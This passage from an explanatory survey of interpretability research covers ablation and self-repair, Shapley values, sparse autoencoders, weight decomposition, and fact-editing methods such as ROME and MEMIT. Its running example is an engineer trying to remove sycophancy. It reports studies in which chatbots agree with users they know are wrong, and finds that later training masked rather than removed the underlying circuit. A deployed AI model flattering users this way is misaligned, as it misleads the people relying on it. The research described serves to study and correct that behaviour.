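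On this account, the backup heads were responding to the name movers all along. However, a negative γ means only that a part contributes more as the core's signal weakens, not that the part opposed the right answer in the intact model. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backups together added 0.57 to the margin in the intact model, so as a group they were helping before the ablation and helped more after it. Spares and cancelling parts can therefore be hard to tell apart. A part that contributes less because another part already makes the same contribution has a negative γ, and it may still be able to make most of that contribution alone.

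The dose formula also shows how crude ordinary ablations can be. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero corresponds to λ = −3 on the true statement, well beyond a full swap, and to λ = 3 on the false one, which strengthens the signal. Replacing the activation with one from another true-or-false prompt has roughly equal chances of producing no change or a full swap. Such uneven doses could explain some of the scatter that Rushing and Nanda saw, even if every part responded in a regular way.

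Ahmad and colleagues' evidence is narrower than their claim that self-repair has a single explanation. They chose the 81 parts for having output weights that raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake", so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about the rest of the network. Most of the evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer. The response follows a straight line only for doses between −1 and 1, and levels off beyond a full swap. A part counted among the 68 if its slope was reliably different from zero, even if the line fitted poorly.

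The test on new doses is also limited, because ½ and −½ lie between doses already used for the fit. Simply joining neighbouring measurements predicted the new ones better than the formula did, so the true response must be slightly curved. This matters little for the main question, because a slightly curved response is still gradual, not a sudden switch. More importantly, some parts may be inactive in the intact model and start working only after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their results do not rule it out.

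### Genetic compensation

Geneticists have found a similar puzzle in zebrafish. In 2015 Didier Stainier's research group reported on *egfl7*, a gene that helps build blood vessels. Embryos had severe defects when the group blocked the gene's products with an injected molecule, but most looked normal when the group disabled the gene itself with a mutation. Other genes with related functions had become more active in the mutants but not in the injected fish. In 2017 Mohamed El-Brolosy and Stainier reviewed many such cases under the name genetic compensation.

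The mutation alone would suggest that *egfl7* hardly matters, just as removing the three name movers suggests that they matter little in GPT-2. In both cases, a second kind of intervention showed that this impression was wrong.

The zebrafish response and the counterweights in the dose study work very differently. El-Brolosy, Stainier and colleagues reported in 2019 that the zebrafish response begins when the cell breaks down faulty RNA copied from the mutated gene. Mutants that made no such RNA did not show the response and had worse defects. The damage therefore triggers a process that raises the activity of other genes. The counterweights have fixed weights and oppose the core on every prompt, so their contribution changes only because their input does. If the engineer restores the deleted component, the model will process the next prompt exactly as it would have before the deletion.

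A gene that permanently represses another, as BCL11A does with fetal haemoglobin, may be a better biological comparison for a counterweight. If the repressed gene is lost, the repression has no further effect, and nothing needs to detect the loss.

### Tests that separate the explanations

Deleting components in groups, as Wang did with attention heads, doesn't separate many small causes from a few spares. Deleting components in pairs gives more information:

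interaction = loss from deleting both − loss from deleting A − loss from deleting B

For the three cases at the start of this section, the interaction is 0 for small causes, 1.0 for spares and 0.6 when B cancels A. A positive interaction therefore rules out simple addition but fits both kinds of compensation. To tell these apart, the engineer can check the effect of deleting B alone. The margin stays the same if B was a spare and rises if B was cancelling A.

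GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and testing every pair would still miss backup heads that matter only when three other heads are removed together. Gong and colleagues found a method that needs fewer runs when an engineer already suspects a particular set of components. She removes that set, then tests whether each remaining head matters more than it did before. For a set of three heads, this takes two runs for each of the 141 remaining heads, plus two for comparison. Gong and colleagues also proved that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can't always distinguish a backup from a component that does nothing, because both may give the same measurements.

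They tested the method on the eight known backups. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the figure was 40%, no better than guessing, so the method depends on removing the right set. The method was less convincing in twelve further tests on several tasks, where its scores correlated only weakly with a direct measure of repair (average rank correlation 0.12).

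An engineer can measure compensation directly by deleting a component and freezing others at the output they had in the intact model, so that they can't respond to the deletion. Any further drop in performance shows how much their response had compensated. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) did this with the Mary-and-John task in six Pythia models. They damaged the heads that retrieve the right name, then froze the backup heads, and then also froze the heads that normally suppress the answer.

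| Weights in the model | Direct contribution removed | Loss of margin | Loss with backups frozen | Loss with backups and suppressing heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, the damage directly removed 0.80 from the margin, yet the margin ended slightly higher than before. Freezing the backups made little difference, but freezing the suppressing heads as well made nearly the whole loss reappear, so most of the repair came from reduced suppression. Reduced suppression contributed a smaller share in GPT-2 XL, where Gupta and colleagues ablated ten heads. Of the 0.97 that the model recovered, 0.32 came from reduced suppression, 0.51 from the other components, and most of the rest from rescaling.

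The three smallest Pythia models lost none of their margin, but in the three largest, the final margin fell by between 54% and 68% of the removed contribution. A deletion that has no effect in a small model may therefore have one in a larger model. This evidence comes from a single task, and a disposition such as sycophancy might behave differently.

By weakening one component in graded doses, the engineer can see how another's response develops, which freezing can't show. If the second component's contribution changes steadily, its response was there all along. If the contribution stays flat and then jumps, the response has a threshold. She should keep the doses within the range of activations the model normally produces, since behaviour outside that range may be an artefact of the intervention.

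Shapley values, which come from game theory, replace the single deletion with an average. Imagine adding components to an empty network one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much the margin changes when A joins. A's Shapley value is the average of these changes. With two components, A is added first in half of the orders and second in the other half:

value of A = ½(margin with A alone − margin with neither) + ½(margin with both − margin with B alone)

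| Explanation | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Both are small causes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Each is a spare for the other | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B partly cancels A | 0.7 | −0.3 |

In each row the two values add up to what the pair contributes together. The two spares, which seemed to contribute nothing when deleted one at a time, share the credit equally, and the cancelling component gets a negative value. In 2022 Kayson Fakhar and Claus Hilgetag used this approach on a small artificial network that played an arcade game. They found that damaging one element at a time gave a biased picture of each element's contribution, while damaging several at once revealed important details that single lesions had missed.

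Shilov and colleagues tested 64 combinations of the six neurons that handle the word after "an", which would be enough to calculate exact values for those neurons. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations, so researchers must estimate the values from a random sample. Many of those combinations leave the network too damaged to produce sensible text, which makes the average harder to interpret.

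A Shapley value also does not predict the result of a particular edit. A component with a value of 0.5 may be one of two spares, in which case deleting it changes nothing, or it may contribute 0.5 independently. The engineer can use the values to decide which components to examine, but she still has to delete the chosen set and measure the margin again.

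## Whether the count of causes depends on the unit and on model size

Before the engineer can delete components in pairs or average over combinations of them, she has to choose which components to list, and that choice largely decides how many causes she finds. Suppose her chatbot's agreement with mistaken users runs through one direction, and fifty attention heads write to it. If the heads are the size of those in GPT-2 small, each has about 197,000 weights, so together they have nearly ten million. She could correctly report one cause, fifty or nearly ten million, depending on whether she counts directions, heads or weights.

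Causes are easier to count in genetics than in neural networks because inheritance has a natural unit, the allele, which a parent either passes on or does not. Neighbouring variants can be hard to tell apart, but nobody can redescribe the genome so that ten thousand variants become one, whereas an engineer can do something close to that with a network.

### One vector, counted two ways

Take a direction d that gives equal weight to 100 neurons. For d to have length one, each of its 100 entries must be 0.1. Suppose the activations x contain 5 units of d, so that each neuron has an activation of 0.5, and suppose the margin is simply the amount of d. Then

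M = x·d = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 + … = 100 × 0.05 = 5

The effective number of components, counted by neuron, is 5² ÷ (100 × 0.05²) = 100. The same activations can be described with new perpendicular axes, the first of which points along d. The activations then become 5, 0, 0 and so on, and the effective number becomes 5² ÷ 5² = 1, although nothing in the network has changed. Suitable axes can just as easily turn activity in a single neuron into 100 equal contributions.

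The two descriptions lead to different edits. Deleting one neuron lowers the margin from 5 to 4.95, and the chatbot still agrees 99.3% of the time. Removing the direction lowers the margin to 0, and the chatbot then agrees 50% of the time.

Some axes are better units for counting causes than others. In a layer of neurons, the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so each neuron is a unit of the calculation. The residual stream has no such built-in axes. In many models, an engineer could apply the same rotation to every list of activations in the residual stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get the same outputs.

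The units a network computes with may be poor units for explaining its behaviour. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that single neurons and attention heads are often polysemantic, that a representation can extend over many heads or layers, and that whole layers are too coarse. They consider how to divide a network into basic parts a central open problem.

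### Heads that hold sycophancy back

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (April 2026), Pandey looked for the heads involved in sycophancy in twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Each model was given a user's answer to a trivia question, and the user asked whether it was correct. Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output differed between users who were right and users who were wrong, then ranked them again using plain true and false statements about other questions. In a model with N heads, Pandey compared the top √N heads of the two rankings. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and 13 of the top 15 were the same in both. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%.

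Setting the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on plain factual statements went from 69% to 70%. These heads normally reduce sycophancy by carrying a signal that the user is wrong, so the ablation removed a check on the disposition and left the disposition itself in place. The heads' contributions in the formula for the margin are negative, much as a protective allele lowers liability. An engineer who deleted the heads with the largest effects, regardless of sign, would have made the model much more sycophantic.

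Factual accuracy did not fall, so other components must be enough for the model to judge plain statements. Pandey reports that accuracy was also unchanged in Qwen3-8B, but it was 50% before and after, no better than guessing.

Heads that Pandey selected by the same rule restrain sycophancy in one model but promote it in Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B agreed with every mistaken user before the intervention, and silencing its 25 shared heads lowered sycophancy by 61 percentage points.

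The study also includes a case where the count does change with the unit. Pandey tested whether models agree with opinions on questions that have no factual answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In five models, some of the same heads ranked near the top for both opinions and facts. But the direction for opinions was nearly at right angles to the direction for factual errors, with a cosine similarity below 0.14. The two kinds of agreement therefore have causes in common when counted by heads, but are almost entirely separate when counted by directions.

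### The same heads in two larger models

Pandey ran similar tests on two versions of Llama with 70 billion weights, this time replacing the heads' outputs with averages.

| Model | Sycophancy before | Change after ablating the shared heads | Change after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39% | +3.5 points (57 heads) | +10.5 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.5% | +3 points (51 heads) | +27 points |

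Removing the direction increases sycophancy because the direction, like the heads, distinguishes mistaken users from correct ones. In Gemma-2-27B, removing it raised sycophancy from 10.5% to 100%.

Ablating the heads had no clear effect in either Llama model, and Pandey gives a different reason for each. In Llama-3.1, the 57 heads are only 1.1% of the total, and redundant pathways may make up for their loss. In Llama-3.3, sycophancy was so rare before ablation that the rate could hardly fall further.

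Neither explanation is well established. In Llama-3.1, the 95% confidence interval for the heads' effect runs from −10 to +17 points, which includes the 10.5-point effect of removing the direction. The heads may therefore matter just as much, and the test may have been too imprecise to detect it. In Llama-3.3, the rate was 3.5%, so it could fall only slightly but could rise a lot, as it did when the direction was removed.

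The liability model suggests a better version of the second explanation. If the margins on different prompts follow a bell curve, the rise from 3.5% to 6.5% in Llama-3.3 takes a shift of 0.30 standard deviations, while the rise from 39% to 42.5% in Llama-3.1 takes only 0.09. A rise of about three points is therefore a larger effect in Llama-3.3. Another of Pandey's experiments supports this reading. Setting the 51 heads in Llama-3.3 to zero, instead of to their averages, moved the margin 4.60 towards agreement. Doing the same to other heads with equally large output weights moved it by 0.17.

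### What later training changed

Meta built Llama-3.3 from the same base model as Llama-3.1 but trained it differently afterward. Sycophancy fell from 39% in Llama-3.1 to 3.5% in Llama-3.3, but the heads' signal persisted. The two rankings shared 57 of their top 72 heads in Llama-3.1 and 51 in Llama-3.3. Pandey concludes that the training masked the circuit without removing it.

However, the signal that persisted is the one indicating that the user is wrong. A chatbot needs that signal to disagree, so its survival does not mean that the tendency to agree also survived intact. With the direction removed, Llama-3.3 agreed with mistaken users 30.5% of the time, compared with 49.5% for Llama-3.1, so the later training had reduced sycophancy even without this signal. But removing this one direction undid most of the improvement, so Llama-3.3's low rate evidently depends heavily on it.

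Pandey also ran a controlled version of this comparison, using direct preference optimization on 1,000 pairs of answers to make two models less sycophantic. The rate of sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Before and after the optimization, Pandey trained a simple classifier to recognise mistaken users from the model's activations, then tested it on plain false statements. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score went from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma, so the information about falsehood stayed almost as easy to read. The experiment does not show which weight changes reduced the sycophancy.

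### Blue strawberries

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (June 2026) measured more directly how much one head matters compared with a group, using models that take both images and text. They showed five models pictures of familiar objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the pictured strawberry was or what colour strawberries usually are. They analysed only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, between 73 and 212 per model.

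The researchers copied each head's output from the run with one question into the run with the other, and selected the heads that pulled the answer most strongly towards the run the output came from. Ablating the selected heads together changed most answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture, but changed at most 7.5% of the answers about the picture itself. The models apparently give the colour in the picture unless these heads supply the usual colour.

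| Model | Heads selected, out of all heads | Answers flipped by ablating all of them | Answers flipped by the best single head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 41.1% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 9.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 18.1% |

In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that the whole group of heads flipped could not be flipped by any single head. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. An engineer who deleted that head would think she had found the cause, but if she deleted any one of the 21 heads in Qwen-VL 7B, she would see little change.

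Lietzow and colleagues describe this as a difference in redundancy, but counting flipped answers can't distinguish heads that back each other up from heads that each have a small effect. If ten heads each added 0.3 to a margin of 2, deleting any one of them would not change the answer, even if the others did not compensate. Ablating single heads lowered the margin by between 0.2 and 1.7, so the other heads did not fully compensate.

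The researchers conclude that the degree of redundancy depends on a model's architecture. The best evidence in the table comes from the two models with seven billion weights, where the best single head flips nearly three times as many answers in LLaVA-NeXT as in Qwen-VL. The contrast between 85.5% and 35.3% is less clear because it compares a model of seven billion weights with one of three billion. The families also differ in training data, which could matter as much as their design.

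### Why this is not a law of scale

In both model families with two sizes, the best single head flips a much smaller share of answers in the larger model. The evidence is too limited to conclude that larger networks spread each behaviour over more components, though this result and the weak effects in the Llama models might suggest it.

The picture study has only two such pairs, and its largest model has ten billion weights. PaliGemma 10B has more than three times as many heads as PaliGemma 3B, so each head is a smaller part of the model. The larger models also answered more of the questions correctly, so the researchers tested them on a different set of pictures.

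In the sycophancy study, both of the 70-billion-weight models with head ablations are versions of Llama. The selection rule also makes a weaker effect likely in large models, because removing a smaller share of a network usually does less. The top √N heads are about 7% of the heads in a model with 208, but only 1.4% in a model with 5,120.

Another of Pandey's tests shows no steady trend with size. Pandey ablated every attention head in a model, then restored the shared heads one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. Bringing sycophancy back to at least 80% of its normal rate took two heads in Gemma-2-2B, one in Gemma-2-9B, eight in Gemma-2-27B and one in Phi-4, which has 14 billion weights. These numbers may be unreliable, since a model without its other heads can hardly process the question and some of the normal rates were very low. The self-repair experiment on six Pythia models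 even suggests that redundancy falls with size, because the larger models compensated less for damaged heads.

A proper test would use models of many sizes that share one design and were trained on the same data. It would remove the same share of attention heads from each model and measure the margin as well as the answers.

### Dictionaries that split their entries

If neurons and heads are poor units, researchers may be able to learn better ones from the network's own activity. The most popular way to try this is with sparse autoencoders, such as the one whose dictionary contained the "toxic persona" feature. Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. A disposition that involves thousands of neurons might then depend on only a few features.

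Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this hope with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 small. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some made the smaller dictionary better at reproducing the activations, which showed that it had been missing information, while others made it worse because they duplicated features it already had. They then trained a second autoencoder on the features themselves, and it split many of them into simpler ones. For example, it split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

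The training method encourages such combinations because it penalises the number of features active at once. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. If a larger dictionary has nine features, one for each combination, a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary therefore has a lower penalty, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

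Broad concepts split in larger dictionaries for a related reason. One small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and a larger one had three features for different kinds of base64 text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning can't avoid splitting concepts that form a hierarchy, so a split isn't evidence that the network lacks the broader concept. Similarly, a small dictionary might have one feature for agreeing with mistaken users, and a larger one might have separate features for agreeing with them about geography, medicine and history. The engineer's count would then rise even though her chatbot hadn't changed.

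Dictionaries also leave out some of the information a model uses. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction from 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Splitting the weights instead

A sparse autoencoder divides up activations, but the weights that produce them remain undivided. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) sets out the case for dividing the weights: gradient descent stores what a network learns in its weights, so it is natural to look for the mechanisms there. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed a way to do this and recovered known mechanisms in toy networks. A larger team then extended the method to a language model with 67 million weights, about half as many as GPT-2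 small. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each table of weights W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of one direction is in the activations and adds a proportional amount of another direction to the output. For activations x, the first piece measures v₁ and adds (v₁·x)u₁. Training optimizes the pieces so that as few as possible are needed for any one token, and so that the rest can be off, on or partly on in any combination without changing the prediction. To enforce the second condition, an adversary searches for the combination that changes the prediction most.

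The model uses about 10,000 pieces in total and an average of 205 per token. The total is not much smaller than the model's 12,288 neurons, but it depends less on the researchers' choices than the size of a dictionary does. When the team varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different definition of "in use".

Some behaviours have fewer causes when we count pieces of the weights instead of heads. Several heads in the model's second layer attend to the previous token. Ablating one piece of the weights that all these heads share greatly reduced their attention to recent tokens, while ablating other pieces of the same weights had no distinguishable effect. The behaviour has several causes if we count heads, but one piece contributes to it in all of them.

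For other behaviours, the count depends on the test. After "The princess lost", the model predicted "her" with a probability of 58.6%. With only six pieces running, the probability was 89.5%. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female, and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. But when the adversary could turn on the remaining pieces by whatever amounts did the most harm, the probability fell below 0.05%. The six pieces can produce the right word, but they can't counteract the rest of the network when it makes other words more likely. It took 150 pieces to keep the probability at 44.3% under the same attack.

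Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem probably affects many published searches for small sets of components, because such searches often switch off everything else at once. The six neurons for the word after "an" passed such a sufficiency test. The count of 150 isn't final either, because a longer search by the adversary found combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces that wrecked the model's predictions, and the researchers do not know how strict the test should be.

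Another example lets us check whether the pieces' effects add up. Given the start of the expression "< u , v >", the model predicts the closing bracket with a probability of 54.7%. Ablating one of the two most important pieces lowers this to 15.8%, ablating the other lowers it to 24.3%, and ablating both lowers it to 4.6%. In log odds, which serve as the margin here, the separate losses are 1.9 and 1.3 and the joint loss is 3.2. The effects add almost exactly, as the liability model predicts, though this is only one pair of pieces on one prompt.

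Researchers cannot use this model to count the causes of sycophancy. It only continues text and was never trained to answer a user, so it has no comparable disposition.

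## Whether locating a behaviour helps to remove it, and whether removal lasts

Suppose the engineer has settled on a unit and found the parts of her chatbot that matter most when it agrees with a mistaken user. She now needs to know whether those are the right parts to edit. Researchers have tested this mainly on facts, such as the city where a building stands, because a fact has one right answer and is easy to check. They found that the parts that matter most are often not the right ones to edit, and that many edits that work at first do not last.

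### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing. They used GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer relative of GPT-2 small with 1.5 billion weights, and ran each prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
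2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put back one saved list of activations, at one token and one layer, and let the model carry on from there.

The effect of that list is the probability of "Seattle" in the restoration run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only what the neurons contributed there recovered as much as 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention heads.

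Meng and colleagues concluded that neurons in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject while the model processes the subject's name, and that attention heads in later layers copy the result to the end of the sentence. Causal tracing shows which activations are enough to restore an answer, but not which ones are necessary.

### Writing a new fact into the weights

To test this account, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the table of weights W through which a layer's neurons write to the residual stream as a memory. A pattern of neuron activity k, the key, goes in, and Wk, the value, comes out. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

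1. It finds the key by averaging the layer's neuron activity at the last token of "Space Needle" over about 50 short, random introductions.
2. It searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when v replaces the layer's normal output. A penalty discourages values that change what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes the weights so that k now produces v:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ ÷ (u·k), where u = C⁻¹k

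C summarises the layer's neuron activity on ordinary Wikipedia text, and dividing by it makes the edit affect common patterns less. The value for another key k′ moves by a fraction (u·k′) ÷ (u·k) of the change made for k. If that fraction is 0.05 for the Eiffel Tower, its value moves a twentieth as much. The edit adds a single pair of directions to one layer, but it can alter all of the roughly ten million weights in the table, so the number of changes depends on whether we count pairs of directions or weights.

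The researchers tested several editing methods on false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". The table shows how often the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one, and how often it still gave the correct answer the higher probability for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected.

| Method | New answer, original wording | New answer, other wordings | Correct answer for similar subjects |
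|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Changing selected "knowledge neurons" | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The method that picked out individual neurons barely worked, like the engineer's first deletion. ROME did far better, but its edits apply in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is in" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so fully removing the fact takes at least two edits.

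ROME also handles only one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, it uses layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first calculates the activations that layer 8 should produce for each new fact. It then works upwards from layer 3, closing a sixth of the gap between the current and target activations there, a fifth of what remains at layer 4, and so on, so that each layer supplies about a sixth of the change. The researchers spread the edits because earlier work had found that edits were more robust when the weights changed less.

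After MEMIT inserted 10,000 facts at once, GPT-J gave the right answer for 96.7% of them, compared with 26.4% before. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, the model gave the right answer for 21.0% of the facts and answered almost no unrelated questions correctly.

### Editing where the fact isn't

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing finds the right place to edit a fact, as the success of ROME and MEMIT had seemed to confirm. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found that many were most recoverable from layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. They then edited each fact at several layers and compared the success of the edit with the strength of the tracing effect at the same layer.

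In layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Always editing the same early or middle layer would have worked as well as using the tracing results to choose one.

However, ROME's average success exceeded 96% in every layer except the last, so there was little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other methods and goals. One goal was to erase a fact by making the true answer less likely, which is closer to what the engineer wants. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more variation for tracing to explain, but tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage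 points.

Both results can be true because each layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose that layers 16 to 20 together give "Seattle" a margin of 4 over "Paris". If an edit to layer 6 adds 8 in favour of "Paris", then "Paris" leads by 4 and the model answers "Paris" 98% of the time. The edit overrides the fact but leaves the weights in layers 16 to 20 unchanged, so those layers may still be adding their 4 for "Seattle".

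Hase and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis and acknowledge that swapping a network's layers usually does great damage, so it should matter where information enters the stream. They still see a use for tracing, which shows where a model's activations carry a fact, though the best place to change the fact may be elsewhere. Some researchers skip tracing altogether. *CounterMoral* (2026) studied moral judgements, which are closer to dispositions than facts about buildings are, and applied ROME to GPT-2 XL at the default layer of its editing software.

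### Editing the step that looks up the fact

Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit worked immediately. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested whether an edit still worked with other kinds of questions and after further training, and found that its location did affect this.

Guo and colleagues used facts about which sport an athlete plays. Earlier research had divided the recall of these facts into two stages. Neurons in certain layers look up the sport and add it to the model's representation of the athlete, and later components extract it and turn it into an answer. To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations and chose the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned three models, from the Gemma and Llama families, to give wrong sports for 16 or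 64 athletes. In one version they trained only the lookup layers, in another only the components that causal tracing had selected, and in a third the whole model. The first two versions trained the same number of weights.

All the edits used prompts of the form "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of". When the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, only the edits to the lookup layers still worked to a meaningful extent. After the tracing-based edits, classifiers could still identify the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly, so the models had apparently learned to change the answer after looking up the right sport.

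Guo and colleagues then retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. The tracing-based models regained up to 63% of the forgotten answers, while the models with edited lookup layers regained about 20%. There were only three sports, so some of these correct answers may have been guesses. Retraining also separated the methods in only one of their tasks. Relearning was too easy when they edited every athlete in a sport, and too hard when the facts were more varied.

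These findings fit with those of Hase and colleagues. Guo and colleagues also found that edits guided by causal tracing were often no better than updating the whole model, but that knowing what a component did helped. If the engineer ranks components by their effect on the chatbot's agreement, she may mostly find the parts that phrase the answer. She might do better to find the step where the chatbot combines the information it has learned with what the user believes, if one exists.

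### How edits fare in use

Many early tests made editing look easier than it is. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on questions that language models had answered wrongly. Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%. When an edited Llama-2 model answered as it would in ordinary use, the average success rate was 38.5%.

Much of the difference came from two features of the older tests. They fed the model the correct words of the answer as it answered, so that one error could not lead to another, and they cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. An edited model might name Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then keep repeating his name, and the older tests would not have counted the repetition against it. Letting the model end its own answer was enough to lower ROME's success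 rate on Llama-3-8B from 95.4% to 47.8%.

A company would also need to make many edits over time. After 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate was about 10%, and for ROME and MEMIT it was no more than 0.2%. Later edits disrupted earlier ones. Making all 1,000 edits together helped MEMIT, but even then no method reached 30%. An engineer trying to remove a disposition through hundreds of small, separate edits could have the same problem.

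Further training can also undo an edit. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, compared 254 combinations of model, editing method and fine-tuning, and found that edits generally faded. In the worst case, fine-tuning Llama-2 after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits reduced the edits' success rate from 93.2% to 50.5%. AlphaEdit confines its changes to directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that further training can therefore overwrite these directions without increasing the model's error. One exception was GPT-2 XL, where fine-tuning all the weights after 1,000 MEMIT edits raised the success rate from 77.9% to 81.2%.

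Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared edited facts with facts the model had learned in pretraining. They removed text related to either kind from the fine-tuning data. With ROME, GPT-2 XL gave the edited answers a probability above 99%, against about 60% for the pretrained facts. Yet fine-tuning eroded the edited facts much more than the pretrained ones. The model's score on pretrained facts fell from 100% to around 80% after editing and then stayed there.

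Wen and Zhang suspect that edited facts are fragile because they are stored in one layer, whereas pretraining spreads facts over many. In support, they found that fine-tuning damaged edits most when it trained the layers around the edited one, while ordinary facts held up about equally well whichever layers were trained. Cheng and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this explanation, because fine-tuning only the unedited layers erased more edits than fine-tuning every layer. Wen and Zhang also mention another possible reason, which is that ordinary facts appeared in many different wordings during pretraining.

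Spreading a behaviour across many small contributions could protect it from further training. Suppose training changes each contribution to a margin at random, typically by 50%. If one contribution supplies the whole margin of 2, the typical change is 1, and the margin becomes negative about 2% of the time. If a hundred contributions supply 0.02 each and change independently, the changes mostly cancel. The typical total change is then only 0.1, and the margin almost never becomes negative. This protection disappears if training pushes all the contributions the same way, as an engineer who trains against sycophancy intends.

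When further training weakened an edit, the model did not usually return to the original fact. One ROME edit made GPT-2 XL name Apple instead of Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. After two training passes through unrelated text, the model's top answers were Intel, Nokia and Google. ROME may therefore have damaged the model's stored knowledge of the original fact, though nothing in the further training encouraged the model to give true answers.

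### Hidden or removed

A model that no longer shows a behaviour may still contain most of what produced it. The behaviour has been suppressed if the weights still make it easier to restore than to teach to a model that never had it. If they do not, it has been removed.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise version for facts. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine training a model in a world where the year was 1949 and then making it forget the date. If forgetting were complete, nobody could tell from the weights which world the model came from. In the language of information theory, the mutual information between the final weights and the answer must be zero:

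I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning method and Y is the true answer.

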